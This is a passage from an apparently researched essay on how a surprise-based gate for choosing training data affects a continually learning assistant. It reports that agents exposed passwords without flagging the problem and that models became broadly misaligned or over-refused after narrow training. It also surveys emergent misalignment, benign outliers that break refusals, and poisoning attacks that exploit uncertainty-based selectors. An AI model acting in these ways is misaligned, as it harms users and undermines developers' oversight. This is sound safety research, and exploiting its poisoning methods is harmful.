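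The theorem covers only the average update, so the two methods can still differ in how much individual updates vary. On simulated robot-control tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found no meaningful difference between their own prioritised method and its evenly sampled equivalent. The prioritised version did better on Atari games, so the sampling itself seems to have helped there.

### From the mean towards the extremes

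The power determines which answer the learner converges on. Suppose the assistant in the running example gives advice on repairs, and 95 per cent of users report that the repair worked, recorded as 0, while 5 per cent report that it failed, recorded as 1. Nothing in the conversations shows in advance which repairs will fail. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.05.

For a power $p$ above 1, the estimate $q$ that minimises the loss satisfies

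$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

These are the results for several settings:

| Loss | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Equivalent power | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 (even sampling) | any | 2 | 0.05 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.10 |
| Squared | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Squared | any | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Absolute | 0 (even sampling) | any | 1 | 0 |
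| Absolute | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.007 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |

The third row uses the settings with which the original Atari system began training, and these double the apparent failure rate. The original system also clipped its errors, but clipping at 1 would make no difference here because no error exceeds 1.

If the estimate starts at the correct value of 0.05, a failed repair has an error of 0.95 and a successful one an error of 0.05. Successes are 19 times as common, but each failure is 19 times as surprising, so half of the draws are failures. This pushes the estimate up, which makes failures less surprising and successes more so. The estimate stops rising at 0.19, when failures make up 19 per cent of the draws.

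Higher powers bring the estimate closer to 0.5, halfway between the two possible outcomes. This distortion occurs only when one outcome is more common than the other. If half of all repairs failed, every power above 1 would give the correct estimate of 0.5.

With absolute error, the best estimate under even sampling is the median, which here is 0. Prioritising moves the estimate up towards the mean, which it reaches when $\alpha$ is 1. Full correction would bring it back to 0. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, among all combinations of loss and priority with the same average push, the push varies least from step to step in the one that uses absolute error. So outlier bias comes from combining prioritised replay with a loss that already emphasises large errors, and a developer can avoid it by choosing the two together.

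Mixing in some evenly drawn examples is a weaker remedy. In the repair example with $\alpha$ at 1, drawing half of each batch evenly would lower the estimate only from 0.19 to about 0.14. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) found that such a mixture was important for stable learning in robot control, but that their method also needed a different loss function to reach its full performance.

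Even full correction can fall short in practice. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that dividing the weights by the largest one in each batch, as is usual, generally changes the average update. With one example per batch, every weight becomes 1 and the correction disappears.

Language models normally train on surprisal instead of squared error, so the formula for the power doesn't apply to them directly, but the same reasoning does. If the assistant drew examples in proportion to their surprisal and also used surprisal as its loss, its estimate of the failure rate would settle at about 0.23.

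### The opposite of robust statistics

Statisticians have long worried about outliers, and they usually respond by giving them less influence. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few extreme values can't move very far. A trimmed mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest few per cent of the data before averaging the rest. The Huber loss, introduced by the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, keeps every value but limits the influence of extreme ones by acting like squared error up to a threshold and like absolute error beyond it.

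A Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives an error of 10 a tenth of the weight it would have under ordinary squared error. Uncorrected prioritised replay with $\alpha$ at 0.6 gives an error of 10 about four times the weight of an error of 1.

Pan and colleagues tested how much noise there can be in the data before emphasising large errors stops helping. They trained networks to fit a wavy curve from 4,000 examples, using squared, cubic and fourth-power errors. With a little noise in the examples, the higher powers did better than squared error. With five times as much noise, cubic error no longer did better than squared error, and fourth-power error did worse.

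The robust approach can underweight extreme values that are real and important. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof consider the risky action described earlier, with its rare reward of 100. Squared error with even sampling finds the true average of 1, while a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives an estimate of about 0.01. In the repair example, an assistant that used the median would assume that repairs never fail.

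### Hard selection

The calculations so far assume that every example has some chance of being drawn. The assistant's gate gives most conversations none, so a developer has to count what gets through. In symbols, the enrichment of any kind of conversation is

$$E = \frac{k/K}{n/N}$$

where $k$ of the $K$ selected conversations and $n$ of all $N$ conversations are of that kind.

Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 conversations are unusual and that all of them rank as the most surprising. They fill 100 of the 500 training places, so 1 per cent of the traffic makes up 20 per cent of the training data, a 20-fold enrichment. A random selection of 500 would include about five of them. Each of the other 9,900 conversations has about a 4 per cent chance of filling one of the remaining 400 places.

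The maximum enrichment from this gate is 20, because enrichment can't exceed one divided by the fraction selected. A stricter gate has a higher maximum. If the assistant trained on only the top 100 conversations, the unusual ones could make up all of its training data, an enrichment of 100. Enrichment is lower if the score is worse at identifying unusual conversations. If only 60 of the 100 unusual conversations got through the original gate, enrichment would be 12.

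In experiments on images, a similar rule strongly enriched the selection for mislabelled examples. Mindermann and colleagues repeatedly drew a large random batch and trained on the 10 per cent of it with the highest loss. An earlier version of the work reports that when 10 per cent of all labels were wrong, the selected examples were "overwhelmingly" the mislabelled ones. If mislabelled examples made up even half of the selection, their enrichment was 5, out of a maximum of 10 if every selected example was mislabelled.

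Selection by loss also favoured examples that were rare but correctly labelled. In one test, 20 of 100 kinds of object supplied 80 per cent of the pictures. Selection by loss picked more pictures of the 80 rarer kinds than random selection did, although each common kind was 17 times as likely as each rarer kind to appear in the final test.

These are the final accuracies in per cent on three standard sets of small images, including the results with wrong labels given earlier for the first set:

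| Image set | Highest loss, clean labels | Random, clean labels | Highest loss, 10% wrong labels | Random, 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 87 | 28 | 85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 54 | 4 | 50 |
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 80 | 16 | 78 |

With clean labels, selecting the hardest examples helped on one image set and hurt on the other two. The differences were small on two language tasks: 87 against 90 per cent for judging whether a review is positive, and 78 against 76 per cent for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. With wrong labels, the rule did very badly on all three image sets. A chat assistant doesn't learn from labels in this way, but the tests show how badly a strict gate can fail when a tenth of the data is unreliable.

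### When rare cases deserve more training

Enrichment is sometimes useful. If 1 per cent of users write in Welsh and the assistant handles Welsh badly, it makes sense to train on more Welsh, but a robust method might ignore those conversations as outliers. Mindermann and colleagues note that data selection could help or harm minority groups. Their own method might favour rare groups because models learn the majority faster, or neglect them because they contribute little to the average loss.

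Whether the extra training distorts the model's estimates depends on whether the model can tell the surprising cases from the others. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof distinguish two effects of prioritising: it gives some situations more training than others, and it makes surprising outcomes look more common within a situation. The first effect can be useful. For example, Welsh text looks different from English text, so extra training on Welsh can improve a model's Welsh and leave its English mostly unchanged. The second effect caused the error in the repair example. Nothing distinguishes a repair that will fail from one that will work, so extra training on failures raises the estimate for every repair.

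Large errors can be a good guide to what is useful when the task is simple. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) tested this in a small grid game, using a training method that learns from fresh experience instead of a long-lived buffer. It reports that favouring steps with large TD errors sped up learning almost as much as directly estimating how much each step helped. But according to the paper, TD errors are also very noisy with this training method, and direct estimates of usefulness seem more reliable.

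Emphasising large errors may also help early in learning. Pan and colleagues proved that cubic error can reduce large errors faster than squared error. In their example, 1,000 predictions all start with an error of 2, and cubic error is at least as fast at reducing the average error to 0.57. Below that point it is slower, because its corrections shrink quickly as errors shrink. By their formulas, cubic error takes about three times as long as squared error to reach an error of 0.1. A learner facing a new subject might therefore benefit from emphasising large errors at first, but would do better to reduce that emphasis later.

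Selecting surprising cases doesn't guarantee that a system learns from the rare cases that matter most. When Pan and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive through a roundabout, ordinary prioritised replay still led to many crashes. They suggest it may not have replayed enough of the crashes. Their method, which used a learned model of the road to generate more high-error situations, led to far fewer crashes with a similar overall score.

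### How surprise fades

Another defence of surprise selection is that it corrects itself, because cases stop being surprising once the model has learned them. Choi measured this in Autolearn. After three passes of training, the average surprisal of 20 new science passages fell from 2.18 to 1.99. Four of them dropped below the fixed threshold of 1.65, so the system would skip them next time.

The decline is slow. The four passages had all started within 0.11 of the threshold, and at the same rate an average passage would need another five or six passes to reach it. Part of the decline didn't come from learning those particular passages, since five unfamiliar passages that the model never trained on also fell, from 1.87 to 1.78. None of those five crossed the threshold, but a general decline could eventually make a gate skip material that the model hasn't learned.

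A fixed threshold and a relative one respond very differently as surprise fades. Return to the repair example, and suppose for simplicity that the reported outcome alone determines each conversation's surprisal. Each night's training moves the estimated failure rate a tenth of the way towards the share of failures among the selected conversations. The estimate then changes like this:

| Nights of training | All conversations | Surprisal above 1.65 | Top 500 |
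|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

At first both gates select only the 500 failures. After two nights a failure has a surprisal of only 1.47, too low for the fixed gate to select it. Successful repairs aren't surprising enough to be selected either, so the estimate stays at more than four times the true rate.

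The relative gate has to fill its 500 places, so it keeps selecting failures until the estimate passes 0.5. Successes are then more surprising, so the gate selects 500 of those instead. The estimate then swings around 0.5, ten times the true rate. The distortion would usually be smaller with real conversations, because their scores depend on many words and one fact would rarely control selection so completely. But the example shows that when an outcome becomes less surprising, this can limit the error in its estimated rate without correcting it.

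The two gates can also become more alike over time. Choi notes that the right threshold changes as the model learns and needs periodic recalibration. If a developer keeps lowering the threshold to match the model's falling scores, the fixed gate begins to act like a relative one.

Fading also helps only if the system keeps its scores up to date. In the curve-fitting task, Pan and colleagues found that updating priorities only for the examples just drawn could work significantly worse than updating all of them after each training step. Prioritised replay updates only the examples just drawn. The assistant scores each day's conversations afresh, which avoids the problem for new conversations but not for any old ones it stores with their original scores.

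Selecting surprising cases can favour those that a model fails to learn, since they stay surprising. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied active learning, in which a system chooses examples for people to label. Across five models and four sets of questions about pictures, a wide range of selection methods did no better than random choice. The methods preferred groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts. Removing more of these questions from the pool made active learning more efficient.

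A gate that selects by surprisal could have the same problem with conversations that the assistant can't learn to predict. If the 100 unusual conversations each day were unpredictable in this way, they would keep their high scores and fill 3,000 of the 15,000 training places in a 30-day month. A fixed threshold would not remove them either, and their share of the selected conversations would grow as the model learned to predict the rest.

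## Can a few unusual cases change a model's values?

The argument that a surprise gate could change a model's values has three steps. First, unusual conversations make up a larger share of what the gate selects than of the traffic, up to 20 times larger in the running example. Second, training on those conversations changes how the model answers in other conversations. Third, the change affects not only facts and wording but also priorities, such as whether the model is honest or careful.

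The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the other two are claims about how language models generalise. Nobody has published a test of these claims in a model that learns through a surprise gate, so the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on chosen examples, and from agents that keep memories outside their weights.

### How one odd text spreads into other answers

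Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of whether learning one odd text affects unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan" or "electrician". The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to scrambled words.

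The researchers trained a model on one text at a time. They put the text into ordinary training material as one of the eight examples in a batch, and repeated this for 20 to 40 batches. Then they gave the model the openings of sentences on the same theme, for example about the colour of sand, and measured how much likelier the keyword had become:

$$S = \operatorname{average}_j \; \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}$$

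Here $k$ is the keyword and $T_j$ is one of the openings. Suppose "vermilion" had a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing each of two openings before training, and afterwards has a 1 in 100 chance for one and a 3 in 100 chance for the other. The ratios are 100 and 300, so the score is 200.

One of the texts associated vermilion with joy. After learning this text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion, and it began to use the word for sand and human skin. The researchers call this spillover "priming."

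Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability that the model gave to the keyword in its text best predicted the spillover. Texts in which that probability was below about one in a thousand, a surprisal of 6.9, caused spillover, and texts above that level caused very little. The pattern held in three families of models. Dividing by a small number doesn't explain the pattern, because all 110 texts with the same keyword share the same starting probabilities on the test sentences. When the researchers rewrote some of the texts to make the keyword less surprising but kept the content, the spillover shrank, which suggests that surprise is one of its causes.

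Three exposures to a text were enough for the pattern to appear, even with 20 batches between exposures. When the researchers inserted two texts on different themes, neither weakened the other's effect. The spillover was much weaker on other themes, so a text about a colour had little effect on sentences about countries or jobs. The link with surprise was also much weaker when the model only read the text in its prompt, which is some reassurance about memories stored as text. The researchers don't know why priming happens. It grew along with memorisation of the text in only one of the three model families.

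The model's average loss on the whole text was among the less reliable predictors of spillover, and the assistant's gate in the running example uses a similar score. Averaging can hide a single improbable word, so a conversation that would cause a lot of priming might score far too low for the gate to select it.

The experiment also measured the model's word choices, not its values. A model that has learned to describe sand as vermilion may still have the same priorities as before.

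### From narrow bad examples to broad bad conduct

The best evidence that narrow training can change a model's values is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad conduct starts to behave badly in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, though their training data contained none of this.

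A small amount of training data can change a model's values. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before training, a judge model rated more than 95 per cent of its answers to 44 test questions as aligned. Afterwards, about 45 per cent were misaligned. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples, or about 295, had slightly more effect than training on the full set, while a random 1 per cent had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1 per cent, about 59 examples, to keep the total amount of training the same, those examples produced most of the misalignment. Repeating the least influential 1 per cent as often barely raised misalignment.

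Fifty-nine conversations would be a small part of one night's training for the assistant. In that experiment, though, the model trained on nothing but bad advice, whereas the assistant's other 441 conversations might be harmless. Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when harmless data dilutes the bad. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. In one version of the test, they also told the model to answer in a format that looked like code. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

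| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing the bad examples with good ones almost removed the misalignment on plain questions, but it remained when the question resembled the bad examples. Some misalignment remained under the code-like format even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. In another test, 20 per cent of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

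*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports the same blind spot in a smaller model. Its training sets held 970 examples. The bad examples, in which the model cheated at its task, all came with a particular instruction. In tests without any instruction, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed between 3 and 5 per cent, whether none or all of the examples were bad.

If the assistant's odd conversations share a feature, such as an angry user or an elaborate role-play, it might therefore change only in conversations with that feature. The change would be narrower than the word "values" suggests, since values are supposed to hold across situations. It would also be harder to find, because standard test questions wouldn't trigger it.

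Researchers disagree about how general emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion weights. Paulo and colleagues found at least some increase in every model they trained on bad advice, including models with as few as 1 billion weights and none with more than 14 billion. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions.

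Features of the training data that have little to do with its moral content can affect misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the examples, but not what they said, could greatly reduce misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found emergent misalignment brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely a side effect of differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between bad and good conduct.

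A more basic difference between these experiments and a deployed learner is that the experiments all trained the model to give bad answers. When a conversation with a real assistant is unusual, it is often because of what the user wrote, and the assistant may have replied well. Emergent misalignment would be a danger if the gate selected conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly. It might, because a well-behaved model should usually give a low probability to a reply that is out of character.

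### Are surprising examples more influential?

If surprising examples changed a model's behavior more than others, selecting them would multiply the risk. Paulo and colleagues tested something close to this by ranking the bad advice by training loss, which for a language model is the average surprisal of the answer, and removing examples from the top or bottom. The ranking was little or no help in identifying which examples mattered. The influential ones tended to be more confident and more obviously wrong, but these traits explained only part of the effect, and the most influential examples differed from model to model.

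Dubiński and colleagues found that surprise mattered in one setting and not in another. They took 5,062 trivia questions and had five models write an obviously wrong answer to each. They then ranked the five answers to each question by how surprising the model they were about to train found them, and made five training sets, from least to most surprising. In one version of each set, every example began with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly, as if playing a game. Developers call this inoculation. Its purpose is to give the model an innocent explanation for the bad answers, so that it doesn't learn to be dishonest in general. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the test repeated the instruction:

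| Model | Inoculated, least surprising answers | Inoculated, second most surprising answers | Not inoculated, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 17.9 to 24.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 15.8 | 5.8 to 17.3 |

In the inoculated models, surprising answers caused far more misalignment than unsurprising ones. Without inoculation, even unsurprising lies caused a lot of misalignment, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 the rate fell slightly as the answers became more surprising. The inoculated case may be the better guide to role-play, where a user asks for conduct that the assistant would otherwise avoid. A gate that picks the most surprising replies could therefore make misalignment worse in role-play. For plain bad conduct, the results give little reason to think that surprising examples are worse than others.

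Surprise might even provide some protection against misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the model's loss on the training data fell. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance. A fixed surprise threshold might have a similar effect to stopping early, because training would drop examples as they fell below it. It is unknown whether this would happen soon enough, and the assistant's top-500 rule has no such stopping point.

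### When harmless outliers weaken refusals

Training on harmless text can also change a model's conduct, and here the choice of outliers made a large difference. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, used two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing anything openly harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta, on either 100 random examples or 100 outliers, which they chose with a score based on the size of the gradient. Then they sent the model 330 harmful requests, and a judge model rated its replies from 1 (harmless) to 5:

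| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole collection | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The untrained model scored 1.18, and training it on openly harmful examples raised the score to 3.55. So a hundred harmless outliers did about as much damage as harmful data. The effect carried over to other models, including one with 70 billion weights, and much of it remained after further training on 2,000 ordinary examples.

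This is probably the closest published experiment to a surprise gate acting on a language model's dispositions. Gradient size is one measure of surprise that memory systems use, and the experiment selected a small set of extreme cases from a large, harmless pool. But gradient size isn't the same as average surprisal, and nobody has shown that the 500 conversations with the highest surprisal would have a similar effect. The models are also old.

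The outliers damaged the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Guan and colleagues draw on an earlier argument that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so training that changes how answers begin can undo it. A model that has lost this habit will help people do harm if they ask. That is a serious change in behavior, but it doesn't mean the model has acquired goals of its own.

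### Does a surprise gate neglect routine good conduct?

A gate also affects a model by what it leaves out. An assistant can usually predict its own responses well when it admits that it doesn't know something, corrects a mistake or politely declines a dangerous request. Such conversations tend to have low surprisal, so the gate will rarely select them.

Suppose the assistant admits ignorance in 1,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations. A random selection of 500 conversations would include about 50 of these. If only one in 200 of the 1,000 is unusual enough to pass the gate, the model trains on five, an enrichment of 0.1. Each night it would practise handling unusual situations but get a tenth as much practice in admitting ignorance as it would from random selection.

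*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that keep the memories most useful for their tasks. A rule such as never running a stranger's code outside a protected environment may seem irrelevant to most tasks, so the agent could gradually drop it. It would then have no record that the rule had existed.

It is less clear whether a language model needs such practice. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five examples of safe conduct to the outliers consistently reduced the harm, which suggests that a little practice helps a lot. But training on 100 random examples left the model about as safe as before, even though these, like the outliers, contained hardly any practice in refusing harmful requests. Training on each full collection made the model only slightly less safe. On this evidence, a lack of practice alone does little harm in a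 short training run. It could matter more over months, or when the training also includes outliers that weaken the habit of refusing.

The neglect can correct itself when the material comes from users. Questions in Welsh, for example, keep arriving whatever the assistant does, so if they became surprising again, the gate would start to select them. This works less well for the assistant's own conduct. If honesty faded, honest replies would become surprising again, but the assistant would also give fewer of them, and the gate can't select replies that the assistant no longer gives.

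### Agents that change as memories build up

Some agents already behave differently after months of use, even though their weights never change and nobody attacks them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies office assistants that store notes on past work and retrieve them later. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records.

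This kind of change is hard to measure because the assistant's inputs can change too. When the researchers ran an assistant on the real mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company nearing collapse, violations rose over time. They also rose for an assistant with no memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed, loaded the memory as it stood after every 200 interactions, and counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without the memory.

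Memory-induced violations still rose as memories accumulated. In two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old memories reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, while a design that kept only recent interactions stayed at about 10 to 20 per cent. These rates come from questions chosen because they had caused trouble before, so they don't show how often violations would happen in ordinary use. Shuffling the interactions changed some results but didn't remove the upward trend.

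Leaking the wrong patient's details is more a failure of retrieval than of values. A second experiment comes closer to showing a change in disposition. The researchers gave coding agents a saved note describing a workflow that would expose passwords, then surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless memories. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents followed the note and exposed the passwords more often as the amount of routine memory increased. No agent flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less influence in a longer text, and that constant routine work with settings and services makes passwords seem unremarkable.

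In these experiments, ordinary memories caused the harm, which doesn't fit the idea that a few unusual cases are to blame. A surprise gate might even have helped by storing less of the routine material. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives more support to the idea that unusual cases matter. It reports that agents became less safe as they gathered experience, and that one remained stable until its safety suddenly collapsed at round 60. The paper takes this collapse as a sign that specific incidents can trigger such a change.

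Accumulating memories doesn't always make agents worse. *TAME* (2026) found an overall decline in trustworthiness as agents' memories evolved on harmless tasks. But in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), a comparison group that gathered only clean memories ended with safety about 14 per cent above its starting level on average. Whether agents get better or worse seems to depend on what the memories contain and how the agent uses them.

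### Will values drift after release or hold steady?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes the fullest case that a model's values may drift. The essay treats learning after release as a new phase of training in which the objective is for the model to do its job well. People change under such pressure too. Someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about time, and someone who works in sales may become more manipulative.

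The essay also predicts that some models will revise their values by thinking about them. It uses researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process of coming to see separate values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, an assistant that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest may rank one of these aims above the others when they conflict. If the assistant keeps learning after deployment, it can retain that conclusion after the chat ends. If many copies share a memory or receive the same weight updates, one copy's conclusion can spread to the rest.

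A surprise gate could add to this, because conversations in which an assistant's values clash are presumably rare, so the gate is more likely to select them. But this part of the case rests on argument. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way, and that some of the resulting changes could be improvements.

One hope for preventing such changes, which the essay partly shares, is character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values and dispositions. A developer could repeat a small amount of it every day before releasing the updated model. The evidence from repairing misaligned models is encouraging but incomplete. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conduct, its answers to plain questions became almost entirely aligned. With the code-like format, 0.41 per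 cent were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. If models can swing back and forth as easily as *An Emergent Mirage* suggests, one round of training wouldn't be enough, and it would have to continue for as long as the model kept learning.

The other hope is bounded updates, which limit how far the model can move from the version its developers tested. Smaller steps seem to help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment in commercial models while keeping 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

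However, small nightly changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose the limit is one unit a night, and the assistant's weights move that far every night. After 180 nights, they will typically be about 13 units from where they started if the moves are in random directions, because the expected distance grows with the square root of the number of moves, but 180 units away if the moves are all in the same direction. A gate that mostly selects the same kinds of conversation could bring the total closer to 180.

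Measuring the limit from the tested version would prevent this build-up, but even a small change in the weights can matter. Paulo and colleagues note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the simplest kind of add-on to a model's weights, which can shift each layer's output in only a single direction. The limit would have to rule out changes like that while still letting the assistant learn anything useful, and nobody has shown where to set it.

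## Can an adversary get chosen material learned by making it novel?

An ordinary user who says something odd isn't trying to get past a gate. An adversary can write many conversations for exactly that purpose and send more every day. Still, an attack on a deployed learner succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Selection:** the gate lets the poisoned items into training.
2. **Effect:** training on them changes the model in the way the attacker wants.
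3. **Survival:** the change lasts through the training that follows.

These conditions can conflict. Wording that makes an item stand out may obscure its lesson, and an item that teaches its lesson well may be too ordinary for the gate to select. No published work seems to test all three conditions on a language model with a surprise gate, so the evidence comes from systems that select by other scores or don't select at all.

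### Images that a classifier is unsure about

The closest direct evidence comes from active learning, where people label the examples that a system picks. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave image classifiers that already worked well a pool of new images, distorted in ways that made the classifiers mislabel them. In each of ten rounds, a classifier picked 1 per cent of the pool, received the correct labels for those images, and trained on everything labelled so far.

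The attacker hid a faint pattern in a few pictures from one class, such as ships. The labels stayed correct, so a person labelling the pictures would notice nothing wrong. The attacker wanted the trained classifier to label any picture with the pattern as a ship. The attacker also had access to the classifier's weights, and used them to tune the poisoned pictures until its predictions for them were very uncertain.

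These are the results in per cent for one standard image set, with 0.5 per cent of the pool poisoned. Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, least confidence looks only at the likeliest class, and margin looks at the gap between the two likeliest:

| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected in round one | Poisoned images selected in all ten rounds | Attack success |
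|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Margin | 32.4 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Entropy | 89.4 | 89.4 | 43.7 |
| Least confidence | 95.8 | 95.8 | 48.2 |

A pool of 10,000 images would contain 50 poisoned ones, and the entropy rule would put about 45 of them among its first 100 choices. Poisoned images would make up 44.7 per cent of that batch and 0.5 per cent of the pool, an enrichment of 89 times, where the maximum possible is 100. The rule selected almost no more of them in later rounds, so over all ten rounds the same 45 would be among 1,000 selected images, an enrichment of 8.9 times, where the maximum possible is 10.

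The attack also did nearly as much damage as it could have. When the researchers forced every poisoned image into the first round, its success rate was 46.0 per cent, only slightly above the result for entropy. Accuracy on clean images was about the same with and without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

However, getting poisoned images selected didn't guarantee that the classifier would learn what the attacker intended. With a different hidden pattern and photographs of house numbers, the entropy rule selected 67 per cent of the poisoned images, but the attack succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Forcing all the poisoned images into training made no difference.

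The effect of poisoned data could survive more easily in this experiment than it would in the assistant from the running example. The classifier kept its labelled images and trained on them again in every round, so each poisoned image had several chances to take effect. The assistant trains on a new set of 500 conversations each night, and later conversations could weaken what it learned from earlier ones.

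### How much the attacker has to know

The attack depended on access to the classifier. Zhi and colleagues also tuned poisoned images on one classifier and used them against another with a different design or just different random starting weights. The advantage over random selection vanished, both in the share of poisoned images selected and in the success of the attack. Common techniques for making attacks transfer between models didn't help. Two classifiers were often unsure about different images, even when they performed equally well.

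This limit matters as much as the 89-fold enrichment. Outsiders can't see the weights of a closed commercial assistant, so if its gate behaved like these selection rules, it would select their tuned items no more often than chance. Even an insider's tuned items could go out of date quickly. Zhi and colleagues suspect that the poisoned images left over after the first round weren't selected because training had changed what the classifier was unsure about. An assistant that updates every night changes in the same way.

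An earlier attack needed much less knowledge. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) studied systems that put a small classifier on top of a large public network, which turns each image into a list of features. Their attacker knew the public network but not the classifier or the rule for selecting images. The attacker made small changes to pictures of different things so that the public network gave them all nearly the same features. The classifier then received conflicting labels for nearly identical features, so it remained uncertain about all of the pictures.

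In one test, the classifier chose 500 images from a pool where clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by about eight to one. All 500 were poisoned, though random selection would have picked only 12.6 per cent of the poisoned images. The classifier's accuracy was 34 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without the attack. The attack still succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time when clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by 50 to 1.

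The two studies are consistent if the attack's success depends on whether the attacker has a copy of the part of the system that determines the score. In the 2021 study, that part was public and frozen. When Müller and Böttinger retrained it along with the classifier, the attack stopped working. A deployed learner built on a model with public weights would fall between these two cases, because an attacker would start with an exact copy that would become less accurate with each update.

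The attackers also had different goals. In the 2021 study, the attacker only made the classifier worse, which is easier than teaching it something specific.

### Selectors of training data for language models

Developers often buy or collect more examples than they want to use for fine-tuning, so they score all of them and train on the best. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, tested what happens when one supplier tailors harmful examples to score well. This is the nearest test to a surprise gate on language models, because one of the scores measures difficulty, meaning how little a question helps a model to predict the answer. That is related to surprisal but not the same. The other two scores in this table measure quality:

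| What the poison taught | Selector | Enrichment | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Difficulty | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0 to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | Quality (DEITA) | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0 to 1% |
| False facts | Quality (DEITA) | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | Quality (AlpaGasus) | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.3 points |
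| Insecure code | Quality (DEITA) | 6.67 | Up to 56 of 90 answers were insecure |
| Insecure code | Difficulty | 0 | Not measured |

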